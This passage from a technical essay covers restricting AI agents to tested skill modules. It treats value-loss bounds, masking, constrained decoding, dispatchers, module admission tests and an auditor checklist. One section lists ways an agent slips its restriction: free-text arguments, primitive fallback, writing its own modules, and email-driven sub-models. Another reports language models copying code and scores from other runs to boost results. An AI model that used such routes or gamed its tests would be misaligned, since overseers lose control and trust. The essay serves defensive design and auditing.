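The best controller does at least as well as this one, so the library's value loss obeys the same bound.

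With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.2 if modules can end after one step and about 0.054 if they must run for at least four. Longer modules lower the bound because the controller makes fewer decisions, each of which can add to the loss. But they also tend to have a larger ε in practice, since the agent commits itself for longer. With four-step modules, the loss per call could reach 0.037 before the bound was as high as it is for the one-step library.

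Abel proves the corresponding result for options that can start anywhere in one region of the environment, such as a room, and stop when the agent leaves it. If every region has an option that loses at most ε from each state in the region, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). The proof assumes only that an option lasts at least one step, and replacing one step with τ steps gives the bound above. Abel also shows that the loss grows linearly with the number of levels when such abstractions are stacked in a hierarchy, with modules calling other modules.

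Abel's second theorem is more useful for finding gaps. If the total loss is at most η, then from every state in every region some option must lose at most η. A single region without a low-loss option therefore rules out a near-optimal controller, however good the options in the other regions are.

The assumption is hard to check because ε depends on V*, which is known only once the task has been solved. Abel gives another condition, which requires some module in each region to have nearly the same effects as the optimal one. But the resulting bound grows with the number of states. In an environment with 10,000 states, an error of 0.001 in each transition probability makes the bound larger than the highest score the agent could get.

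The assumption must also hold for each new task, because a new reward changes V* and therefore ε. A library for fetching cups might lose only 0.01 per call on that task, but lose everything when the robot has to turn off a tap that none of its modules can operate.

An agent that plans ahead can lose more than the bound allows, because its predictions of what its modules will do can be wrong. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris, 2024) studies agents that plan only with a given set of options and learn a simplified model of their effects. It bounds the loss from errors in this model, compared with planning with perfect predictions for the same options. Any loss from a missing option is additional.

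### A corridor where the agent must stop on the goal

A robot stands in a long corridor divided into cells. Its primitive actions are moving one cell left, moving one cell right, and stopping. It earns a reward of 1 for stopping on the goal cell and nothing for stopping anywhere else. With γ = 0.95, reaching the goal after n single-cell moves and stopping there is worth 0.95^n.

Its designer now replaces the single-cell moves with modules that each cover a fixed distance, and keeps the stop command. Each distance has two modules, one for each direction. A module that covers four cells takes four steps.

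| Distances the modules cover | Goal 10 cells away | Goal 5 cells away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (primitive moves) | 10 steps, value 0.60 | 5 steps, value 0.77 |
| 3 and 4 | 10 steps, value 0.60 | 11 steps, value 0.57 |
| 4 and 6 | 10 steps, value 0.60 | Unreachable, value 0 |
| 4 only | Unreachable, value 0 | Unreachable, value 0 |
| 4, 8 and 12 | Unreachable, value 0 | Unreachable, value 0 |

With moves of 3 and 4, the robot reaches the farther goal by going 3, 3 and 4 cells, which takes no extra steps. To reach the nearer goal, it must go forward 4, back 3 and forward 4 again, which takes 11 steps instead of 5. A designer who tested only the farther goal would conclude that the library never adds steps.

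If the robot can move only 4 cells at a time, it can stop only on every fourth cell, so it can't reach either goal and loses all the reward from those tasks. Adding moves of 8 and 12 gives it six modules but doesn't let it stop anywhere new. The library with moves of 3 and 4 has only four modules and lets the robot stop on every cell, because going forward 4 and back 3 moves it by one. Coverage depends on how the modules combine, so a designer can't judge it by the number of modules alone.

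The corridor also shows how loose the bound can be. With moves of 3 and 4, the largest loss from a single decision occurs when the robot is one cell from the goal. Its best module takes it past the goal to a cell two away on the other side, losing about 0.18. Every module lasts at least three steps, so the bound on the total loss is about 1.24, which is more than the largest reward available. The actual value loss is at most about 0.30, when the goal is two cells away.

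A single-cell move would remove the loss but also give the robot back its primitive moves. Isaza, Szepesvári and colleagues (2008), in *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions*, faced the same problem in planning routes to different goals. They group nearby states into clusters and build options that lead from each cluster to its neighbours. These options are built once and reused for every goal. They bring the agent near the goal, and a separate "goal-approach" policy then takes it to the exact state. On their sample problems, this was about a hundred times faster than a leading planner, and the routes were close to optimal. However, the goal-approach policy depends on the goal, so a library fixed after training could not supply one for a new goal.

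A robot can also pass through places where it can't stop. If it can only move 4 cells at a time, it can't stop 10 cells away, but it crosses the tenth cell on its way from 8 to 12. The missing module therefore wouldn't protect anything in that cell.

### Why a small set cannot suit every reward

The designer of the corridor could list the possible goals, but methods that learn modules without a task have to prepare for rewards that nobody has specified yet. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* uses a geometric argument to show how far modules that maximise mutual information fall short of this.

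Suppose a robot's environment has only three states, the kitchen, the corridor and the study. A policy that spends 70% of its time in the kitchen, 20% in the corridor and 10% in the study corresponds to the point (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), with earlier steps weighted more heavily than later ones. The points for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners, which in this case is a polygon inside a triangle.

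A reward that depends only on the state is also a list of three numbers. If being in the study earns 1 and being elsewhere earns 0, the reward is (0, 0, 1), and the policy's average reward is 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Because the average reward is a weighted sum, every reward has at least one optimal policy at a corner. Each corner is also the best point for some reward, so a library containing an optimal policy for every possible reward needs at least one policy at each corner.

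Mutual information leads to a much smaller set:

1. The objective equals the average distance between each module's point and the average of all the modules' points, where distance means the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
2. Maximising it puts modules only at corners, and only at those farthest from the average. All the modules end up equally far from it.
3. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free coordinates, because its entries must add up to 1. The common distance is one more unknown, which makes |S| in total.
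4. Each module adds an equation, since its distance from the average must equal the common distance. Barring coincidences in the positions of the corners, |S| unknowns can satisfy at most |S| such equations.

The method therefore learns at most |S| distinct modules, while the polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| corners, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of primitive actions. With ten states and four actions, the polytope could have up to 4^10 corners (more than a million), but the method would learn at most ten modules. Many environments have fewer corners than this, but the method can also learn fewer than |S| modules. In one example with three states, it finds only two. Asking for more labels produces duplicate modules.

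Each learned module is optimal for some reward, but an agent that only picks the best one for a new task will often do worse than it could. A controller that switches between modules can produce behaviour that no single module produces, which may help, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The analysis also assumes that each module can have its own parameters, whereas in practice one network usually produces all the modules.

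The same paper has a more encouraging result about using the modules as a starting point for further training. Suppose an opponent picks the reward after seeing the starting point, and the agent is then penalised for any reward it misses and for how far it moves from that starting point. The best starting point is then the average state distribution of the modules that maximise mutual information. The proof assumes that the agent can directly and exactly adjust the share of time it spends in each state, without gathering data or working out how to change its network. The paper calls this model of learning somewhat unrealistic.

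Even if the assumption held, an agent restricted to its existing skills could make little use of the result. Further training produces a new policy, so either the library changes or the agent forgoes the improvement. The theorem supports using mutual information to prepare for more learning, but it gives little support for freezing the modules and relying on them alone.

Newer methods take into account how far apart the modules' states are. *METRA* (2023) replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, so two modules score better for ending at opposite ends of a building than in adjacent cells. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes several such methods, including ones that measure distance by travel time or by differences in language descriptions. These methods encourage modules to cover more of the environment, but they don't ensure that a module will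 suit the next reward.

### Choosing policies for the worst-case reward

A designer can instead find the task that the library handles worst and train a policy for it. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) does this for tasks that share an environment and whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. For the household robot, the features might be cups delivered, liquid spilled and noise made. One task might put a large positive weight on cups and a small negative weight on noise, while another might reward silence above everything else.

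For each task, the controller picks the policy with the highest expected score and follows it throughout. This is a strict form of skill-only control with a single call per task. The algorithm builds the library as follows:

1. Draw a reward at random and train a policy for it.
2. Find the weights for which the best policy in the library scores lowest. The weights have a fixed overall size, so the search can't make a task worse merely by multiplying every penalty.
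3. Train a new policy for that reward.
4. Add the policy if it beats the library's current score on that reward, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Step 2 is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves quickly, so nearly all the computation goes into training the policies. Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy raises the worst-case score. When the algorithm stops, no single further policy would raise it.

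They also show which policies a designer can delete without lowering the worst-case score. Once the algorithm has found the worst reward, the designer needs to keep only the policies that tie for the best score on it. Deleting the others can still lower the score on easier tasks, so it makes sense only if the designer cares more about the worst task than the average one.

The libraries were tested on 500 random rewards in a grid world with items to collect or avoid. The algorithm's library reached an average score of 0.1 with four policies. Libraries with one policy trained for each feature needed seven policies to reach the same score, and libraries trained on random rewards needed nine. The difference in score between libraries of equal size was modest, but the algorithm was designed for the worst case, so there was no particular reason to expect it to have the highest average.

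The worst reward may also be one that nobody would set. If exactly one of d features is active at each step, a reward that penalises all of them equally gives every policy a score of −1/√d, so no library can do better on that task. It is therefore better to restrict the weights to tasks that somebody might plausibly want.

"Worst case" here means the task on which the agent earns the least reward while still trying to do well, not the worst thing the agent might do. If the list of features omits spills, the algorithm can add a policy that spills tea on every trip and still meet its guarantee.

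Designers can get better performance from the same policies by combining them in each state. *Generalised policy improvement* scores every primitive action by the highest value that any policy in the library assigns to it, then chooses the action with the highest score. Zahavy and colleagues show that this never does worse than picking one policy for the whole task. But the agent is then choosing among primitive actions again, and may choose one that none of its policies would have taken.

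With one policy per task, a library that is optimal for every weighted sum of the features often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) train a controller that can change the weights in every state, for example by putting more weight on speed in the corridor and on avoiding spills near the desk. They prove that with this controller, a library no larger than the one with one policy per task is enough to solve all the same tasks optimally. In their experiments, it was considerably smaller. This combination can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features.

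The performance is impressive, but the small library is enough only because the controller can blend its policies at every step. A designer who needs the agent to use only tested modules has to give up blending and either keep more modules or accept a larger loss of performance.

### Adding modules until the loss levels off

Since the theory relies on quantities that designers rarely know, they have to choose the size of a library largely by experiment. A reasonable procedure is to add modules one at a time and watch the loss on tasks that played no part in choosing them:

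1. Collect tasks that represent the agent's intended work, including rare ones, and divide them into three groups, for choosing modules, for deciding when to stop and for a final test.
2. Estimate the best achievable score on each task. A learner with only primitive actions may fail on long tasks, so use the best result from any source, such as mixed control or a human operator.
3. Add the candidate module that most reduces the loss on the first group.
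4. Retrain the controller with the same amount of training each time, and measure the loss on the second group. Record the average, the worst task and the number of tasks that the agent can't complete at all.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until further modules bring no improvement beyond the variation between training runs.
6. Try removing each module in turn, and leave out any whose absence makes no difference. Then measure the loss once on the third group.

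Adding modules can lower the score the agent reaches, as it did in Abel's four rooms, because the controller has more to learn from the same amount of training. The best achievable score can't fall, since the controller can ignore the new modules. If the measured loss starts to rise as the library grows, the designer should therefore train one of the larger libraries for longer before concluding that the extra modules are harmful.

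A flat stretch can also be misleading, because some modules help only in combination. If the goal is one cell away in the corridor, the agent can't reach it with only moves of 3 or only moves of 4, but it can with both. A designer who tried them one at a time would reject both. When tasks remain that the agent can't complete, it is worth trying modules in pairs, or training a new module for the task it does worst on, as Zahavy and colleagues do. Removing whole groups of modules, as Cupiał and colleagues did with families of skills in their NetHack agent, can also reveal such dependence.

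Averages hide this kind of gap. Suppose each of 100 tasks is worth 1, and a library loses nothing on 99 of them and everything on the last. The average loss is only 0.01, which looks negligible, but the failed task could be critical to safety, such as turning off a stove.

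## Making the agent unable to act outside the library

A designer who accepts a value loss to restrict an agent needs the restriction to hold. Some part of the system has to remove the actions outside the library, because an agent that is only told or rewarded to use its modules can still take other actions. How the system removes them depends on whether the controller chooses from a fixed list, writes text or outputs a numerical code.

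### Masking choices in a reinforcement learner

A controller trained by reinforcement learning is usually a network with one output for each choice. If it has outputs only for modules, it can't choose anything else. If the network also has outputs for primitive actions, or if some modules have preconditions, the designer can add a *mask*, which removes the unavailable choices before the controller picks one.

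Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four choices. The network assigns each choice a score, here 1.0 for all four, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(score of a) / sum of exp(score) over all choices

Each of the four choices therefore has a probability of 0.25. If the third choice is unavailable, the mask replaces its score with −100,000,000. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33, because the formula divides all the probability among the remaining choices.

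The mask works however high a probability the network gives the forbidden choice. If the original probabilities were 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 and 0.01, the mask would still block the third option. But the controller would then choose at random among three options that it had given very low probabilities, so the agent could still behave poorly.

A mask can also enforce preconditions. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) count an action as valid only if it is applicable and safe. For instance, opening a door requires a closed door next to the agent, and an action that leads into lava is invalid. A similar rule for the household robot would work only if the software could distinguish a hot oven from a door.

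The usual alternative to masking invalid actions is to subtract reward for each one. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game about harvesting resources. On the largest map, agents with masks scored 40, while agents with penalties averaged 0.5 at most. Zabounidis and colleagues found one reason why training without masks goes badly. A single network handles every state, so learning to avoid an action where it is useless also makes the agent less likely to take it where it is needed. In the game Craftax, the probability of descending while standing on a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 early in training.

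The mask has to keep running for as long as the agent does, because an agent trained with a mask does not necessarily learn to respect the restriction by itself. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score on the largest map fell from 40 to about 17, and the agent tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. In Craftax, one of Zabounidis and colleagues' agents scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it.

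Zabounidis and colleagues also trained a network to predict which actions are valid, for cases where the true mask is unavailable. The network was about 99% accurate, and the agent scored 43.2 with it. That accuracy is good for a game, but a safety precondition that fails one time in a hundred is a weak safeguard. The software already has the list of modules, so it doesn't need to predict which modules exist.

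### Limiting what a language model can write

A language model could in principle write anything, including a command that belongs to no module. *Constrained decoding* prevents this by applying a mask to each piece of text. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
2. A checker tests which of these tokens could continue a valid output.
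3. The software sets the probability of all the others to zero.
4. It draws the next token from those that remain, and the process repeats.

The designer defines valid outputs with a *schema*, a formal description of the permitted module names and their arguments. If open-the-door is the only module whose name begins with "open-the-", a model that has written "open-the-" can only continue with "door".

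Several companies offer this as a setting. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that its setting forces the model's tool inputs to match the schema. According to Cohere's *Tool use parameter types*, its version guarantees that the model won't invent tool names or parameters, will include every required parameter, and will use the right type of data for each parameter.

None of this ensures that the call is sensible. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models wrote valid calls every time without a schema, and adding one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested two small models whose output had to name a real function. Without reasoning first, one model chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the other in 9.5%.

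A schema can even cause unwanted calls. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of ten tool names leaves no way to answer "none of these", so a model might call a weather service in response to a legal question. A skill-only agent therefore needs an explicit option to do nothing or ask for help. Even that may not prevent unwanted calls. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), a list of permitted names raised one model's accuracy in choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1%. But on a different test, a smaller model's reliability fell from 83.6% to 60.9% even though the list included a "None" entry, probably because the list biased the model towards calling a tool when none was suitable.

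### The dispatcher

The *dispatcher* is ordinary software that sits between the model and the environment. It receives the model's output, looks up the module name in the library and checks the arguments. If both are valid, it runs the module; otherwise, it refuses the output. AI Engineer's *Structured outputs*, an industry guide, recommends treating whatever the model writes as an "untrusted proposal" until separate software has checked it.

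A designer who already uses a schema still needs a dispatcher to check every call, because a schema restricts calls only when its enforcement is switched on. In mistral.rs, a program for running language models, strict checking is optional for a developer's own tools. According to mistral.rs' *Strict tool calling*, when the option is off, the program still reads tool calls but doesn't require their arguments to match the schema.

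The dispatcher also has to be the agent's only route to the environment. If the robot's controller runs on a computer that can send commands straight to the motors, the agent may be able to bypass it. The safest arrangement is to run the dispatcher as a separate program and give it the only password or connection that the motors accept.

The designer must also decide what happens after the agent's output is rejected. When a model playing NetHack outputs no valid action, Cupiał and colleagues' software substitutes a default action and tells the model that its output was invalid. For a household robot, the default should be something like standing still, though even that is a poor choice if the robot is holding a pan over a flame.

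### Bounding a latent code

In a *latent-skill* agent, such as SPiRL or PLAS, the controller outputs a numerical code for a decoder. To restrict the agent, the designer has software clip each number in the code to a fixed range, and freezes the decoder so that the same code keeps its meaning. With PLAS's range of −2 to 2, the code (0.4, 3.1, −2.6) becomes (0.4, 2, −2).

Clipping each number separately still permits some very unusual codes. If all ten numbers in a code equal 2, each is within the range, but the code lies √40, or about 6.3, from zero. Codes drawn from a standard bell curve in ten dimensions typically lie about 3.2 from zero, and fewer than 2 in 100,000 lie beyond 6.3. The decoder is unreliable that far out, so the software should also limit the code's total distance from zero. To limit the agent to a finite list of modules, the software can replace each code with the nearest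 of a few that engineers have tested.

### How a restriction stops restricting

*Open arguments.* Suppose the household robot has five modules, four of which take an argument. Its designer first lets it send only five prepared messages, then replaces them with any text of exactly 100 characters made up of the 26 letters and the space.

| Module | Permitted argument | Calls before | Calls after |
|---|---|---|---|
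| stop | none | 1 | 1 |
| open-the-door | one of 3 doors | 3 | 3 |
| go-to | one of 4 rooms | 4 | 4 |
| pick-up | one of 6 objects | 6 | 6 |
| send-message | one of 5 messages, then free text | 5 | 27^100 |
| Total | | 19 | about 10^143 |

An engineer can test all 19 calls in an afternoon, but nobody can test 10^143 calls, even though the library still has five modules and every call still fits the schema.

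How much this matters depends on what receives the text. A message to the robot's owner can mislead her, but text sent to a program that executes commands can make it do anything it is able to do. For example, mistral.rs by default applies strict schemas to a tool that runs Python code. A schema can ensure that the code arrives in the right format, but the code could still delete a folder. File paths and web addresses cause the same problem if the agent can fill in any value. The designer can prevent this by having the agent choose from a list of values, such as approved recipients, or by having the dispatcher check each value against such a list.

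Letting an agent fall back on primitive actions in any way turns skill-only control into mixed control. In one of Cupiał and colleagues' NetHack games, a guard in a vault told the agent to drop its gold, and the library had no skill for this. The agent, which ran on GPT-5, used primitive commands to drop all 650 pieces and then went back to its skills. This was the right move in the game, but the same commands would have let it drop anything else. Training does not necessarily make the fallback rare. For a Llama model under mixed control, primitive actions made up 33.3% of calls before reinforcement learning and 32.0% afterwards.

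*Permission to write modules.* An agent that can add functions to its library can wrap any primitive actions in a new function and call it. The dispatcher will accept the call because the function's name is now on the list. The agent shouldn't be able to write to the library while it operates, and the dispatcher can compare each module with a stored fingerprint to detect changes.

Further training can change what a module does. When one network produces all the modules, as in DIAYN, training one module can alter the others, so freezing only the modules that seem dangerous may not work.

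A module called handle-the-email might pass each email to a second language model that can use a web browser and a command line. The controller makes one permitted call, but the second model then decides what to do, and anyone who sends an email may be able to influence that decision. The second model therefore needs its own restriction. For example, it could be allowed to return only one of four labels, such as "invoice" or "complaint", which ordinary code then acts on.

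### SPACE: skills in training, primitives in use

An agent can also learn from a skill library without being limited to it. *Act More, Decide Less* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPACE, a method for training language-model agents to issue several primitive actions at once. One of its test environments is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a cooled tomato in a microwave.

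During training, a language model turns successful runs into a library of short programs, each divided into smaller routines. The agent can call these programs in some training runs. The software then replaces each call with the primitive actions it produced, split at the boundaries between routines. The agent learns from these rewritten runs how many actions it can safely take before looking again. After training, it has no access to the library and writes one to six primitive actions at a time.

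A Llama model trained this way succeeded in 94.5% of tasks in unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, compared with 88.3% for a version trained without the skills. The library helped, but it doesn't restrict the finished agent, which can combine the environment's commands in any order.

The library also changes throughout training, because the system adds new programs every five training steps after checking only that they compile and that their functions take the right inputs. Yang and colleagues designed SPACE for performance and don't claim that it confines the agent, but someone who read only that it "uses a skill library" could easily assume that it does.

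### Stopping a module that is already running

Even if the list is perfectly enforced, the controller cannot react while a module runs unless something can interrupt the module. If the robot sends 20 motor commands per second, a module of 300 commands delays the next decision by 15 seconds. Yang and colleagues warn that even their short groups of actions may be risky in safety-critical settings, because the agent observes its surroundings less often. In SPACE, the software abandons a group early only if it reaches an invalid action, so it still carries out a valid action that has become dangerous.

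Termination conditions can shorten the delay. In Cupiał and colleagues' software, checks called panic handlers run after every primitive action and end the skill if, for example, a hostile monster has come within reach. These checks respond only to events that somebody anticipated. In the training experiments, the software also limited each skill to 100,000 primitive actions. On the household robot, that limit would let a module run for 83 minutes, so a safeguard would need a much lower one.

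The agent also needs an external stop that doesn't depend on the controller or the module. The dispatcher can check for a stop signal before it passes on each primitive action. If it checks only when a module ends, a module stuck in a loop will never stop.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also do damage. A robot that cuts power to its arm may drop a kettle, and an office agent may halt after deleting an old invoice but before saving the new one. A stop therefore works better if it triggers a fixed, tested routine, such as putting the kettle down or restoring the old invoice. A fixed routine also prevents the controller from using interruptions to combine parts of different modules.

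### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can find out whether an agent is really restricted by testing the system as people will use it:

1. Examine the deployed agent's actual outputs. If it writes primitive actions, a skill library used in training is irrelevant.
2. Switch off the schema or mask in a test copy, then send the dispatcher an invented module name and a raw primitive action. It should refuse both.
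3. Search for other routes to the environment, such as a command line, a stored password or a direct connection to the motors.
4. Write down every argument and its permitted values, and count the possible calls. Treat a module that accepts code as able to do anything that code can do.
5. Make a module fail and send a malformed output. Check that neither gives the agent access to primitive actions, and that any default action is safe.
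6. Try to add or alter a module from the agent's own account. Compare the code and network weights before and after a period of use.
7. Trace everything that each module calls, including other models, and apply the same tests to those.
8. Start the longest module and trigger the external stop halfway through. Measure how long it takes to work and see what state it leaves behind.
9. Match every primitive action in the environment's own log to a permitted module call. Any action without a match came by another route.

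## Testing a module before it is admitted

A dispatcher can restrict an agent to the modules in its library, but it can't make those modules safe. The methods that produce modules include little testing, so someone has to test each module before adding it to the library.

### An admission procedure

An engineer could test the household robot's open-the-door module as follows:

1. Write down the preconditions (a closed, unlocked door within reach), the promised result (the door is open and the robot is standing still), a time limit, and a list of unsafe events, such as hitting a person or tearing off the handle.
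2. Set one pass mark for successes and another for unsafe events.
3. Freeze the module and record a *hash* of its code and network weights, the stored fingerprint that lets a dispatcher detect changes.
4. Draw test cases at random from everything the preconditions allow.
5. Run every case, and count successes, harmless failures and unsafe events separately.
6. Admit or reject the module, and store the results with the hash.
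7. Go back to the first step after any change.

The engineer should draw the test cases only after freezing the module, because anyone who knows the cases can fit the module to them. Language models with access to a computer sometimes do this without being asked. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited 58 early runs of a system in which a language model writes robot skills. In five, the model had read and copied code, notes or scores from other runs on the same machine. The researchers discarded those results and isolated the model from then on.

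A test needs to count unsafe events as well as successes, because a success rate of 97% doesn't show whether the other 3% of runs wasted time or injured someone. Counting only unsafe events isn't enough either, since a module that does nothing would pass. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) report making this mistake in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*. Their safety layer for a simulated robot removed 98 to 100% of violations on five tasks, but it did so by cancelling nearly all of the robot's movements. They had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the robot's workspace, and their original test did not record whether it completed any tasks.

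*TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027) applies a similar procedure to the instruction packages that language-model agents use. The software freezes and hashes each candidate, then gives every revision a new hash and repeats all the checks. An agent tries out the package in an isolated environment, and the software checks for both task success and safety violations in the same run. In a test with 155 attack cases, repairing packages in this way cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 19.4% for an agent running GPT-5.5. Since some attacks still succeeded, passing such checks doesn't make a package safe.

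Changes outside the module can also affect test results. Bai and colleagues never compare runs from computers with different graphics cards, drivers or motion-planning software, because small numerical differences can change the outcome on the same test case. An engineer who updates any of these should test the modules again.

### Robot skills written in advance by a language model

Bai and colleagues had a strong language model write robot skills in advance, so that the model doesn't have to run while the robot works. The robot has two arms and works at a cluttered table in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the skills in most attempts, which the researchers call campaigns. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote them in the other five.

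A campaign runs as follows:

1. The model writes two drafts of a skill. Each contains code for recognising objects, a set of short routines, a complete program for the task and a written description.
2. Software runs both drafts on about 45 practice layouts, meaning arrangements of objects on the table, and keeps the better one.
3. The model revises the skill for up to ten rounds and sees how each version does on the practice layouts. The software also tests promising versions on about 40 hidden layouts, but never shows the model those results.
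4. The software freezes the skill and then draws 100 new layouts for an exam.
5. The skill passes if it succeeds on at least 95 of the layouts without a single *safety abort*, which is when the software stops a run because, for example, an object has fallen off the table. It must also be reasonably fast and no worse than earlier versions.

Four of the seven tasks yielded seven frozen skills between them. The other three yielded none in 18 campaigns.

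| Task | Campaigns | Exam successes out of 100 | Safety aborts per exam | Frozen skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a can to a pot | 3 | 98–100 | 0 | 3 |
| Put a phone on a stand | 3 | 95–99 | 0–1 | 2 |
| Stack two bowls | 3 | 95–98 | 0–4 | 1 |
| Place a burger and fries | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Hang up a mug | 2 | 96–97 | 1 | 0 |
| Place a pair of shoes | 5 | 78–94 | 0–1 | 0 |
| Stack three bowls | 11 | 78–95 | 3–16 | 0 |

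Counting aborts separately changed many of the verdicts. In the first 20 campaigns, all with Claude, 12 skills succeeded at least 95 times, but five of them failed the exam because they each aborted one to four times. A gate based only on successes would have admitted all 12.

Extra practice did not eliminate the aborts. In three further campaigns on the three-bowl task, Claude had 128 usable practice layouts instead of 43 and could see every abort on them. In one campaign it reduced the number from 36 to 4, but no version reached zero, and there were 8, 5 and 3 aborts in the three exams. Most aborts happened because an object left the workspace. Bai and colleagues suspect that the motion planner is the cause, because it steers the arms around the table and each other but does not account for the objects on the table. They have not tested this explanation.

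Five of the seven frozen skills were first drafts that needed no revision. Revising a draft usually worked better than starting again. In all eight campaigns that compared the two, revised versions did better on average than fresh drafts on the hidden layouts. But when Bai and colleagues compared only the best version of each kind, revision was ahead in five campaigns and fresh drafts in three.

Each frozen skill cost between $4.29 and $8.22 in model fees, or $55 counting the failed campaigns among the first 20. Bai and colleagues then tested three of the seven skills on 50 new layouts each. With the code running alone, the robot succeeded in 148 of 150 runs. It succeeded in 147 when a language model, DeepSeek-flash, read the description and chose which routines to call, which cost less than a tenth of a cent per run.

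DeepSeek-flash was under skill-only control, because it could move the robot only through the skill's routines. But it usually made one or two decisions per run, mostly by following the standard plan in the description. The result is therefore good evidence that frozen modules keep working without their author, but much weaker evidence that a cheap controller can choose well when a task requires real choices.

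The researchers all work for technology or robotics companies, which may have a commercial interest in the method, and they did not test it on a physical robot. They chose most of the tasks after trying them out, looking for ones of medium difficulty. The safety checks ignored unrelated objects on the table, so a skill could knock one to the floor without triggering an abort. The exam layouts were new but came from the same kind of scene as the practice layouts, so the scores may be misleading if conditions change.

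### How much a clean exam proves

Suppose a module causes an unsafe event in a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent. The probability of 100 clean runs is then (1 − p)^100. A 95% interval extends up to the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 0.036.

A module with no unsafe events in 100 runs could therefore have a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if the robot opened doors 50 times a day, it would cause almost two unsafe events a day on average.

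With n clean runs, the upper limit is about 3.7/n. Lowering it to 0.1%, or one event every 20 days for the same robot, takes about 3,700 clean runs. If one unsafe event occurs during the test, about 5,600 runs are needed. Bai and colleagues' simulator completed about 51 usable runs an hour in each of four parallel slots, so 3,700 would take roughly 18 hours. This is practical in simulation, but testing on a physical robot would take far longer, and the unsafe events would be real.

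The result of a short exam with a strict pass mark also depends heavily on luck. If the exam consists of 100 runs and allows no unsafe events, a module that has an unsafe event in 1% of runs passes 37% of the time. A module with a 3% rate passes only about 5% of the time, but if an engineer tests ten such modules, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Bai and colleagues don't let a skill retake its exam, but each new campaign on the same task is another chance for an unsafe skill to pass.

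They ran four of the rejected skills on another 300 layouts each to check the verdicts. One phone-stand skill, which had failed because of a single abort, had none in the 300 new runs, so its rejection was probably bad luck. Two of the skills for stacking two bowls had 8 and 11 aborts, which confirmed their rejections. The two-bowl skill that had passed with no aborts later had one abort in 50 runs with code alone and two in 50 with DeepSeek-flash.

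It is therefore better to base the pass mark on the upper limit than on the number of events seen. An engineer might require an upper limit of at most 0.1% for the handle-tearing module, but accept 5% for a module that can at worst crease a tablecloth. She should also fix the number of runs in advance, because the calculation doesn't hold if she stops as soon as the results look good. If she wants the option of stopping early, she needs a sequential test designed for it, which Bai and colleagues recommend.

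Successes have an interval too. For a skill that succeeds 95 times out of 100, it extends down to 88.8%.

### When modules follow one another

A task that needs 20 module calls can fail at any of them. If each call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 20 succeed about 82% of the time (0.99^20). To finish the task 95% of the time, the robot would need modules that each succeed about 99.7% of the time. The risk of an unsafe event accumulates in the same way. A module with no unsafe events in 100 test runs could still have as much as a 3.6% chance of one per call. If every call carried that risk, 52% of tasks would include at least one unsafe event. At 0.1% per call, 2% of tasks would.

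Failures are often not independent, because each module starts where the previous one stopped. Suppose open-the-door works from 99 of the 100 places where the robot might stand. An engineer who tests it equally from all of them measures a success rate of 99%. But if go-to-the-door always stops in the one place where open-the-door fails, the robot never opens the door, even though both modules passed their tests.

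*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) avoids this problem by requiring a stronger guarantee. Each module, like an option, has a set of permitted start states. From every one of them, the module must reach one of a set of end states within a time limit with probability at least p. For any two modules, either all of the first module's end states are permitted start states for the second, or none of them is.

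For a fixed sequence of modules, the guarantee then follows step by step:

1. The robot begins in a permitted start state of module 1, which therefore succeeds with probability at least p₁.
2. Every end state of module 1 is a permitted start state for module 2. Wherever module 1 stops, module 2 succeeds with probability at least p₂, so both succeed with probability at least p₁p₂.
3. Repeating the argument for n modules gives at least p₁p₂…pₙ.

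With 20 modules at 99%, this again gives 82%, but that figure is now a minimum and doesn't require failures to be independent. Neary and colleagues prove a more general version for controllers that choose among modules as they run.

Neary and colleagues tested this approach in a simulated labyrinth where 12 modules each crossed part of the maze and some rooms contained lava. Every action had a 10% chance of going wrong, and the system had to reach the goal safely at least 95% of the time. The shortest route required one module to cross a lava room with 97% reliability, but after all its allotted training it reached only 88%. The planning software then switched to a longer route around the lava, which met the 95% requirement. The software's predicted success rates closely matched the measured ones.

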